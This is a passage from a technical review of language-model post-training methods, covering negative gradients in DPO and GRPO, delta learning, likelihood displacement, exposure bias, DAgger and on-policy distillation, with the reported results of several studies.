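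The KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task predicted how much the trained model forgot. The fit was closer in a small image-recognition experiment ($R^2=0.96$) than for language models ($R^2=0.71$). It is still unclear why a larger shift on one task should damage performance on others. The theory also doesn't quite match the measurement: according to the theorem, on-policy training minimizes the divergence of the new policy from the old, but the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence of the old policy from the new.

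In the image experiment, the model had to indicate whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. The researchers could therefore calculate which correct labels were closest to what the model already tended to output. SFT on those labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did, and SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. Fixed data can therefore work as well as fresh samples if it leads to a nearby solution. Such data is hard to find for a language model because a person writing a demonstration can't tell which of many good answers is closest to what the model would have produced. Sampling from the model finds a close one automatically.

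## Learning from bad answers

SFT trains a model only on answers it should give. Reinforcement learning and DPO also lower the probability of answers it should avoid. The part of an update that does this, called the negative gradient, could give these methods an advantage over SFT even with the same prompts and raters.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO update the model in the direction

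$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where the baseline $b$ is an estimate of the reward to expect, such as the group's average in GRPO. If an answer's reward is below the baseline, the update makes that answer less likely. DPO's updates follow

$$\beta\,w\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],\qquad w=\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_l)-s_\theta(x,y_w)\big),$$

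which pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The weight $w$ starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 once the chosen response's score is 3 higher, so DPO does little to pairs it already ranks correctly.

SFT directly trains a model only to make the example answers more likely. Since probabilities add up to 1, some other answers must become less likely, but not necessarily the bad ones. Tajwar and colleagues found that training only on chosen responses made the rejected responses more likely too.

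### Where the probability goes

Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and only C is right. The model computes a number called a logit for each answer, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. One step against A, with a learning rate of 1, lowers A's logit by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. It raises each other answer's logit by that answer's probability, so B's rises by 0.3 and C's by 0.1.

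| | A (wrong) | B (wrong) | C (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After one step against A | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| After five steps against A | 0.2% | 97% | 2% |
| After one step toward C instead | 41% | 28% | 31% |

Most of the probability that A loses goes to B, because B was already more likely than C. After five steps, the right answer is less likely than it was at the start. But if B had been the right answer, the same five steps would have raised its probability from 30% to 97% without anyone showing the model a right answer. Penalizing mistakes works well only when the model's next most likely answer is right.

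Fresh samples fix this problem, because the model will produce B more often and training will then penalize B too. Averaged over the model's own samples, penalizing A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time changes the logits of A, B and C by −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09. Rewarding C 10% of the time and ignoring the wrong answers gives the same average change. So with fresh samples and right-or-wrong rewards, penalizing wrong answers doesn't add a new update direction on average.

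Bad answers can still matter, because real training draws only a few samples per prompt. Rewarding one right answer takes probability from everything else, including right answers the model didn't sample, whereas penalizing one wrong answer leaves those alternatives available. With a fixed dataset, the two kinds of update can differ even on average, and nothing stops the drift toward B.

### Same comparisons, with and without the rejected answers

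Tajwar and colleagues tested the effect of bad answers by comparing DPO with SFT on only the chosen responses. They used fixed comparison data, so fresh samples couldn't explain the results. DPO did much better when the best response was the shortest possible, which the reference policy rarely wrote, but the two did about equally well when the best response was of average length. DPO also improved more than SFT on two datasets of general requests, as scored by a reward model.

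DPO and SFT have different losses, so the rejected answers may not explain the whole gap between them. A small simulation, with sequences of 10 symbols and a known reward, came closer to isolating the effect of rejected answers. The researchers took a method that imitates the best of several samples and added a term that lowers the probability of the rejected ones. The added term improved the method substantially and closed much of its gap with IPO, a method related to DPO.

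Learning from bad answers seems to add to the benefit of fresh samples. Tajwar and colleagues also ran a version of DPO that repeatedly sampled new responses, ranked them with a reward model and trained on the pairs. On the tasks where short responses were best, it beat both offline DPO, which lacked fresh samples, and methods that imitated good fresh samples without penalizing bad ones. It also beat PPO, which uses both fresh samples and bad answers, so the way a method uses bad answers matters too.

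### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split reinforcement learning into its two halves. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems, with eight samples per problem. One run updated only on correct samples and another only on incorrect ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

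| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct samples only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect samples only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct samples weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, training on incorrect samples produced nearly all of GRPO's gain in pass@1 and, unlike GRPO, did not lower pass@256. Training on correct samples made the model's answers much less varied, so extra attempts helped less. The differences at pass@256 on AIME are small. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is just two problems.

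With unlimited fresh samples, the two halves would have had the same average update. The difference between them therefore probably comes from drawing only eight samples per problem and making several updates on each batch. It's also unclear how much of the gain depended on knowing which answers were wrong, because this model has also improved greatly with random rewards, and Zhu and colleagues did not run that comparison.

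*Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the test on tasks that the models could barely do, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for the combined run. On MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-7B started at 40.8%, both halves worked well. On SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, penalizing wrong answers did nothing by itself:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Llama3.1-8B, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
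| None | 40.8% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Incorrect samples only | 68.7% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Correct samples only | 70.3% | 24.8% | 13.0% |
| Both | 71.0% | 42.6% | 21.0% |

This is what the softmax example would predict. When right answers are very rare, most of the probability taken from one mistake goes to other mistakes. But adding incorrect samples to correct ones raised Qwen's SynLogic score by another 18 points, so bad answers that are useless alone can still help when combined with correct ones. The combined run also had more samples to learn from, which may explain part of the gain.

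Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested three models and also found that training on correct and incorrect samples together worked best. Training on only one kind made a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 worse. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without reasoning when trained only on correct samples, and eventually produced garbled text when trained only on incorrect ones. Zhu and colleagues likewise report that performance declined after hundreds of updates on incorrect samples alone.

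Tang, Zhan and colleagues got their best results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving correct samples half the weight of incorrect ones, while Zhu and colleagues used a tenth. Tang, Zhan and colleagues also found that penalizing mistakes led the model to write more phrases it hadn't used before, which they call "discovery". Garbled text also contains many new phrases, so this measure alone doesn't show that the model found new ways to solve problems. Some methods that train only on correct samples nearly match GRPO, so learning from incorrect samples isn't always important.

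### What the negative half does during training

When a method both rewards good answers and penalizes bad ones, it is hard to tell which half caused a change in the model. To separate the two, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, collected the trained model's responses to held-out prompts. They then returned to earlier checkpoints and calculated whether each half of the next update would make those responses more or less likely, by taking the inner product of its gradient and the gradient of the loss on the responses.

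On prompts like those in training, most of DPO's effect came from the positive half. On helpfulness prompts from another dataset, the positive half moved the model toward its final responses early in training, while the negative half moved it away. Later, the two halves switched directions. Removing either half while it opposed the final responses lowered win rates, so this opposition was useful. Wang and colleagues suggest that it works like a regularizer, a term that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, and that the negative half may help DPO generalize better than SFT.

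In PPO and GRPO, the negative half consistently moved the model away from its final responses. Wang and colleagues interpret this shift as keeping alternatives open, which fits Zhu and colleagues' results at pass@256. The shift doesn't contradict the averaging argument above, which was for answers scored simply as right or wrong, whereas the PPO runs used a reward model's graded scores. Wang and colleagues also improved all three methods by varying the strength of the negative half during training.

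However, the final responses are only where training happened to end, and may not be the best the model could have given. An update that moves the model away from them could be exploration toward better answers or just interference. The removal experiments help distinguish the two, but only for DPO.

### Learning from two weak answers

If a model learns from the difference between two answers, neither answer has to be very good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this with responses from models weaker than the one in training. They removed every response by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better from a public comparison dataset. They then used the remaining data to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had an average benchmark score of 63.9. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the score to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised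 it from 63.9 to 64.5.

A simpler experiment made the cause clearer. The researchers used the number of bold headings in a response as a stand-in for quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average:

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

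SFT moved the model toward using three headings, while DPO trained it to favor more headings. The DPO comparisons contained no information about when to stop, and the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. The last two rows rule out a general effect of DPO training as the cause.

The method also worked in a full training recipe. Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. They paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 57.5, with responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and always labeled the larger model's response as better. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4. DPO on the original Tülu 3 comparisons, which used much stronger models to write responses and GPT-4o to judge them, raised it to 63.0. Even pairs from Qwen models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters, which averaged 45.8 and 34.3,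 raised the average to 59.3.

Geng and colleagues prove that this can happen in logistic regression, a simple classifier. Let $\alpha_0$ be the cosine similarity between the student and the perfect classifier, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ the similarities for the better and worse teachers. The useful part of the signal is proportional to

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2),$$

which is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other. With similarities of 0.5 and 0.3, the teachers classify about 67% and 60% of cases correctly, and they can still improve a student with a similarity of 0.8, which is right about 80% of the time. The teachers' errors also push the student in wrong directions, but with many dimensions those directions are usually almost unrelated to the student's own errors. The student has to stop before it learns too many of the teachers' mistakes.

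Delta learning makes RLHF's success weaker evidence that raters have superior judgment. Training on comparisons can beat imitation even when neither answer in a pair is better than what the model already writes, and even when the labels come from a rule as crude as "the larger model is better". A rater who can't write or recognize an answer better than the model's might still improve the model by correctly ranking two worse answers.

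### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

As the comparison of online and offline training showed, DPO and related methods can make even the chosen responses less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability goes to equally good answers, but it doesn't always go to them.

They showed this by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely.

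This can happen because a language model computes all its logits from shared internal representations. The representations of "No" and "Never" are similar, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share. The update then follows the remaining difference, which may happen to favor "Yes". If the model could change each logit independently, DPO would raise the logit of "No", lower that of "Never" by the same amount and leave the rest alone, so "No" would always become more likely.

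The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt and used DPO to teach the models to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training made one refusal less likely to favor the other. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models had generated the responses themselves, so starting with on-policy data didn't prevent the problem.

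Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the chosen response, stopped the fall in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar in the model's internal representations worked better, raising refusal rates. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. Very different pairs can also harm training. Geng and colleagues found that pairing responses from a 72-billion-parameter model with responses from a 14- or 32-billion-parameter one made their 8-billion-parameter model worse. Both responses became less likely during training, and both were probably better than what the 8-billion-parameter model would have written.

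GRPO has a similar problem. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that the probability of correct answers sometimes barely rose or fell. Wrong solutions often share many valid steps with right ones, and penalizing the whole response makes those steps less likely too. *ResRL* (2026) tries to remove the part of the penalty that overlaps with the representations of correct answers.

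It is hard to choose which bad answers to use, because the most informative ones may also be the most dangerous to penalize. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) argues for training on wrong answers with plausible reasoning, and cites evidence that models learn more from near misses than from random errors. But *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) shows that penalizing wrong answers similar to right ones also lowers the right ones' probability the most.

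### Penalties without a limit

Training can't raise the probability of a good answer above 100%, and going from 50% to 100% adds only 0.69 to its log-probability. Lowering a bad answer from 1% to one in a million subtracts 9.2, and training could keep lowering it forever. The updates to its logit don't shrink as the answer gets rarer. In the softmax example, the first step lowers A's logit by 0.4, but once A is very rare, each further step lowers it by almost 1.

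With fresh samples, the model soon stops producing A and so stops being penalized for it, but with old samples the penalties continue. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that these continued penalties eventually make a model's behavior degenerate unless something limits the updates. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) also found that GRPO runs on old samples collapsed after training had made bad answers too unlikely.

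*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces collapse mainly to at most 0.5% of updates, all on bad samples where a token's probability had already dropped by more than 0.5. One fix is to block those updates. PPO's clipping rule and DPO's shrinking weight also limit how far a bad answer's probability falls, and *BAPO* (2025) adjusts the clipping limits during training so that bad samples, which outnumbered good ones in its experiments, don't dominate. But *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes that early stopping, baselines and KL penalties all work by partly or fully ignoring bad answers, so they also reduce what a model can learn from old bad answers.

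### Telling that an answer is bad

A bad answer is useful only if someone or something can tell that it's bad, or at least worse than another. But raters don't have to be better at judging answers than at writing them. A teacher who can write a perfect solution can also mark a student's mistakes, and the marks may help the student in ways the solution doesn't. A rater who couldn't solve a problem may also notice that the last line of an answer contradicts the first.

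The judge doesn't have to be very accurate if its errors are random. Suppose each right answer earns 1 and each wrong one −1, but the judge mislabels a quarter of all answers at random. If training uses fresh samples, the average update has the same direction but is half as large. Consistent errors are worse, because training reinforces the mistakes that the judge always accepts.

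## Recovering from the model's own mistakes

Demonstrations rarely contain the mistakes that a model makes. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something different. When it answers a user, it has to continue from its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Suppose the model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes 398 instead of 408. If no demonstration continued from a wrong product, SFT hasn't taught the model whether to carry on or check the calculation.

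The exposure bias explanation is narrower than the general argument for on-policy training. Sampling from the current policy changes both which answers get scored and which prefixes (the text so far) the model learns to continue. Exposure bias concerns only the prefixes. If it accounts for much of RLHF's advantage, a model should improve a lot from being shown how to continue its own half-written answers, even if no answers are scored.

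| | Guidance at every token | Judgment of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's prefixes | SFT on demonstrations | DPO on a public comparison dataset |
| The model's own prefixes | On-policy distillation | RLHF, GRPO |

SFT and RLHF are in different rows and different columns of the table, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the prefixes. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model guides a student model on text the student generated, differs from SFT mainly in the prefixes.

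### How errors compound

The theory comes from imitation learning, where a robot or game player learns by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose each of $T$ steps costs between 0 and 1, and the learner $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ at a rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert gets into. Then the learner's expected total cost satisfies

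$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\varepsilon T^2.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the extra cost can be as high as 10. The learner has about a 10% chance of making a mistake in the 100 steps, and a single mistake may take it into unfamiliar situations where it gets every remaining step wrong.

Interaction with the expert during training can reduce this. If the learner's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the learner itself gets into, the bound becomes

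$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,\varepsilon T,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u=1$, the extra cost is at most 0.1 instead of 10.

So the linear bound depends on whether the expert can recover from mistakes. If the expert needs five bad steps to get back on course, the extra cost can reach 0.5. If the expert can't undo a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is 10 again. The comparison also assumes the same $\varepsilon$ in both cases, although a learner may find it harder to be right 99.9% of the time in situations its own mistakes created.

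Real tasks can come fairly close to the quadratic bound. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem for which the expected number of mistakes is 4.7 with these values of $\varepsilon$ and $T$. The number is the same if each output should copy the previous one, so one error makes every later output wrong until a second error cancels it.

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to get the better bound without using any reward. It starts by training a policy on the expert's own behavior. That policy then performs the task, mistakes included, and the expert labels every situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. After roughly $uT$ rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies the linear bound up to a constant,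 where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected.

For a language model, an action is a token and a situation is a prefix. A human expert using DAgger would have to supply the right next token after every prefix of the model's answer, which means 500 labels for a 500-token answer. This is probably one reason nobody trained the early instruction-following models with DAgger.

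### When plain imitation is enough

The quadratic bound treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed while $T$ grows. But longer demonstrations contain more information, so the error rate per step might fall. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that it can, for the same loss that SFT uses. Their result requires that the expert always act the same way in the same situation and that the learner be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. The learner must also use shared parameters at every step, as language models do. With $n$ demonstrations, the learner's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

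$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could end up with. The number of steps doesn't appear.

The proof uses the chance that the learner ever disagrees with the expert, instead of the error rate per step. Until they first disagree, both are in the same situations. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so training only on the expert's situations has no disadvantage.

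Suppose some number of 100-step demonstrations brings the chance of any disagreement down to 10%, or about 0.001 per step. By this argument, the same number of 1,000-step demonstrations also brings it down to 10%, which is now about 0.0001 per step. If the learner can lose at most 1 point per step, its maximum average loss grows linearly, from 10 points to 100. Had the error rate stayed at 0.001 per step, the quadratic bound would have been 1,000 points. If the whole answer is instead scored as right or wrong, the average loss is at most 0.1 at either length.

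Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on this in general, even when mistakes are easy to fix. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 steps to 500 did not make imitation noticeably worse. Imitation did get worse with length when a small GPT-2 model had to close sequences of brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences needing a more complex policy.

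Human writing doesn't meet the first condition, because people don't answer the same question the same way every time. When the expert varies like this and mistakes are penalized at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the answer's length after all, and asking the expert for help during training doesn't generally fix this. If each answer gets a single score instead, the number needed still doesn't depend on length, but halving the shortfall takes about four times as many demonstrations rather than twice as many.

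Another condition fails when the model is too small to represent the expert, and Foster and colleagues leave open how much interaction would help in that case. But they show that interaction can help enormously on some tasks even when the model can represent the expert exactly. They construct a two-step task in which the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but a bad first move is easy to correct. Pure imitation needs a huge number of demonstrations to learn the first move, while DAgger quickly learns the correction without learning the first move. They acknowledge that the example is contrived, but it shows that recovering from mistakes can be much easier to learn than avoiding them.

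### Does it happen in language models?

Concern about exposure bias predates RLHF. In 2015, Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the correct earlier tokens with the model's own during training. The target is still the next token of the original text, though, which may no longer be a sensible continuation. In DAgger, the expert would provide a new target. Also in 2015, Ranzato and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train text generators on scores for their own complete outputs, partly to remove exposure bias.

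Researchers disagree about how much a model's earlier mistakes harm the rest of its text. He et al. (2019) argued that language models have some ability to recover, so distortions need not keep growing as the text gets longer. Arora et al. (2022) argued that errors do accumulate, and explained this with the imitation-learning theory above. Both studied models much weaker than today's. The harm could be smaller or larger in more capable models, which make fewer mistakes but write much longer answers.

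*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) trains models to answer questions in languages such as Thai and Korean from documents in English. The English documents make English words more likely in the answer, and each one the model writes makes another more likely. A model fine-tuned only on answers written entirely in Thai has had no practice at switching back to Thai.

*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made a more general measurement, comparing a student model's next-token probabilities after its own reasoning with those after a teacher's reasoning on the same questions. The difference grew as the reasoning got longer. This doesn't show that the student was making more mistakes, because two correct solutions also diverge as they get longer, and the sensible next tokens would differ too.

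### Taking back a mistake in words

A common objection to language models is that they can only add tokens, so a wrong line stays in the context and affects everything after it. If each token had a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, a model would complete a 10,000-token answer correctly about once in 22,000 attempts.

Reasoning models do far better than that. Before Zhao and colleagues trained it to write shorter answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 10,178 tokens per answer and got 59% of its answers right. If every error were fatal, it could make only about one error in 19,000 tokens. It is more likely that many errors aren't fatal. A model can't delete a wrong line, but it can write "However, that product is wrong" and redo the calculation. In the linear bound, $u$ then corresponds to a few extra sentences.

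This only works if the model detects the mistake and has room to correct it. A 48-token summary leaves no room for correction, though it also has far fewer places to go wrong. Exposure bias may therefore matter differently in the early RLHF studies than in today's reasoning models.

The position paper *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that SFT prevents models from learning to correct themselves, because every demonstration implies that all the preceding steps were right. It proposes giving extra weight to "recovery tokens", which bring a flawed answer back on course. The claim about SFT is too strong for demonstrations that include corrections, as the long solutions written by reasoning models often do. Training on these can teach a model to correct the teacher's mistakes, but it is less clear whether that carries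 over to the model's own, different mistakes.

Wang and colleagues tried to teach recovery from mistakes directly with SFT. The student writes a solution until the teacher assigns a step too low a probability. The teacher then continues from the last acceptable step. The training example consists of the student's text with the mistake left in, a word such as "However", and the teacher's continuation. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, this method raised a 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy on AIME 2024 to 34.2%, compared with 21.3% for ordinary SFT on the teacher's solutions.

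Most of that gain doesn't depend on training on the mistakes. When the researchers cut out the flawed part and trained on the acceptable steps followed by the teacher's continuation, accuracy was still 32.1%. The difference from training with the mistakes included was 5 of 240 attempts.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation is essentially DAgger with a language model as the expert. The student generates an answer, and the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities after every prefix of that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The teacher needs only one forward pass over the student's answer because it doesn't generate any text.

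Comparing SFT with on-policy distillation from the same teacher is the most useful experiment for separating exposure bias from raters' judgment. SFT trains the student on answers the teacher writes, while on-policy distillation uses the same teacher probabilities that produced those answers to grade the student's own, so the teacher can't be a better judge than writer in the usual sense. If on-policy distillation still beats SFT, the advantage must come from something else, and the obvious candidate is that the student trains on prefixes it wrote itself.

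*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method in its modern form. The teacher was a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, and the students were 4 to 38 times smaller. Compared with the usual distillation methods, training the students on their own text produced average gains 2.1 times as large on summarization, 1.7 times as large on translation and 1.9 times as large on arithmetic.

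They also kept the teacher the same and varied the share of training text that the student wrote. On school mathematics problems, performance generally rose with that share once it passed 25%. In summarization, on-policy distillation on 5% of the articles, without any human-written summaries, beat ordinary distillation on all of them. So the ordinary method didn't do worse for lack of articles, although the on-policy student did get new text to learn from at every step. The direction of the KL divergence doesn't explain the result either, since forward KL also worked well on the students' own text.

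Wang and colleagues report a comparison with newer models, in which Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 18.8% | 21.3% | 69.0% |
| On-policy distillation | 32.9% | 30.4% | 79.2% |
| SFT with the student's mistakes and corrections | 33.8% | 31.7% | 79.0% |

On-policy distillation scored 9 to 14 points higher than SFT with the same teacher, and it used no reward. The table doesn't include the student's score before this training, so some of the gap could come from SFT damaging a model that had already been post-trained. The paper's own method, in the last row, used an ordinary SFT loss and did about as well as on-policy distillation. So a student can get much of this benefit from a fixed dataset, provided the dataset starts from text the student wrote.

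Neither of these studies says how much of reinforcement learning's gain on-policy distillation can reproduce. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* quotes a comparison from the Qwen3 technical report that does:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
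| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation produced 154% of reinforcement learning's gain on AIME and 135% of its gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in a tenth of the computing time. Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024, and on-policy distillation on about 77,000 more prompts brought it to 70%. By extrapolation, SFT alone would have needed around 2 million prompts to reach 70%.

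We can't conclude that exposure bias explains all of reinforcement learning's advantage, because the Qwen teachers were stronger models that had themselves been trained with reinforcement learning. Their probabilities already reflected that training, so the student could copy the results of their search for good answers, while the reinforcement learning run had to do its own search.

### How much depends on the teacher

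*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the teacher. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers. One teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way, and the other was that same model after further reinforcement learning. The student gained little from the first teacher and much more from the second. The pattern was the same with a pair of Qwen teachers.

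If the student's main problem had been unfamiliar prefixes, a larger teacher's guidance on those prefixes should have helped more than it did. So most of the benefit seems to come from what the teacher learned through reinforcement learning. But the SFT-only teacher had never been trained on its own mistakes either, so it may not have been able to continue well from a flawed prefix, and reinforcement learning could have taught the other teacher to do so.

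Li and colleagues then reversed the experiment. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled it toward its own earlier version, always training on text the student was currently generating. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained. This is expected, since it can reach zero loss only by matching the teacher. But distilling toward the 7-billion-parameter SFT-only teacher lowered the student's score to about the same level, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student had before distillation. Training on a model's own prefixes therefore doesn't preserve good reasoning if the teacher's guidance leads away from it.

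The student also has to be able to use the guidance. Li and colleagues gave a base model two teachers with broadly similar scores, and it learned more from the one whose most likely tokens overlapped more with its own. When distillation failed because the overlap was too low, ordinary SFT on the teacher's answers before distillation could make it work.

### The teacher on unfamiliar ground

On-policy distillation trains the student on text it wrote itself, but that text is unfamiliar to the teacher. A strong teacher would rarely have written the student's flawed steps, so the probabilities it assigns after them may be poor guidance. Wang and colleagues call this "reversed exposure bias" and describe ordinary SFT as having the opposite version of the same problem.

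Their evidence is mixed. They found that teachers consistently gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did, and took this as a sign that the teachers' feedback mostly steers the student away from its own tokens without indicating what to do instead. But any teacher that differs from the student will give those tokens lower log-probabilities on average, because the student sampled them from its own distribution. (The average gap is the reverse KL divergence, which can't be negative.) They also found that the teacher's next-token probabilities after the student's text differed increasingly from those after the teacher's own text, but this could also happen without mistakes.

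Removing the backtracking step from their method is a better test, since the teacher then has to continue from the flawed text instead of the last acceptable step. Accuracy fell from 34.2% to 30.8% on AIME 2024 and from 85.6% to 82.8% on MATH-500. Li and colleagues also report that the teacher's guidance gets less reliable further into the student's answer, and that training becomes unstable at late tokens first. The bias therefore looks real, but on-policy distillation still beat SFT by a wide margin in the paper that named the bias.

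An example from Thinking Machines Lab shows another way for the teacher to fail. A question asks how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, and the student treats it as pure arithmetic. The teacher, which answers correctly on its own, heavily penalizes the tokens where the student starts down the wrong path. It doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from what the student has already written. Guidance like this teaches the student to avoid the mistake, but not to notice it after making it.

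A reward for the correct answer would penalize that ending, however natural it looked. *Distill Where the Student Goes* combines such a reward with a teacher's guidance on the student's own prefixes, and reports a better overall score than either gives alone. With the reward alone, the share of answers in the right language sometimes fell by as much as 27 points. Adding the teacher's guidance prevented these drops. The small student also sometimes scored higher than its 70-billion-parameter teacher on one measure of overlap with the reference answers.

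## Scoring whole responses instead of tokens

SFT compares a model with a demonstration one token at a time. The loss rises whenever the model gives the demonstrator's next token a low probability, whether the token it rated more likely was a synonym or a wrong digit. A reward model or verifier scores only the finished response, so a harmless change in wording shouldn't lower the score. RLHF could therefore do better just because it optimizes a score closer to what users care about.

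Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the demonstration is "The product is 408". Partway through SFT, the model opens with "The product is" in 90% of its responses and "That comes to" in 10%. After either opening, it writes 408 in 60% of cases and 398 in 40%.

| Response | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The product is 408 | 54% | 1 |
| The product is 398 | 36% | 0 |
| That comes to 408 | 6% | 1 |
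| That comes to 398 | 4% | 0 |

The one-digit error is six times as likely as the correct paraphrase. The SFT loss can also rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. A model that always gets 408 but uses the demonstrator's opening only 1% of the time has a loss of $-\ln 0.01\approx4.6$. A model that always copies the opening but gets the number right only half the time has a loss of 0.69.

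One reason Stiennon and colleagues gave for training on human feedback is that maximizing likelihood doesn't distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones. This matters when data, model size or training time is limited and part of it goes to learning the demonstrator's wording. A model that could match the demonstrator perfectly would get the facts right too.

Whether to score tokens or whole responses is a separate issue from exposure bias, since DPO can apply whole-response labels to other models' text and on-policy distillation applies token-level targets to the model's own text. Distillation beat reinforcement learning in the Qwen3 comparison, so scoring individual tokens isn't a weakness in itself. A teacher's probabilities cover many acceptable wordings instead of the single one in a demonstration.

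### How one score reaches every token

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by the reward minus a baseline $b$. Since that log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[(R(x,y)-b)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

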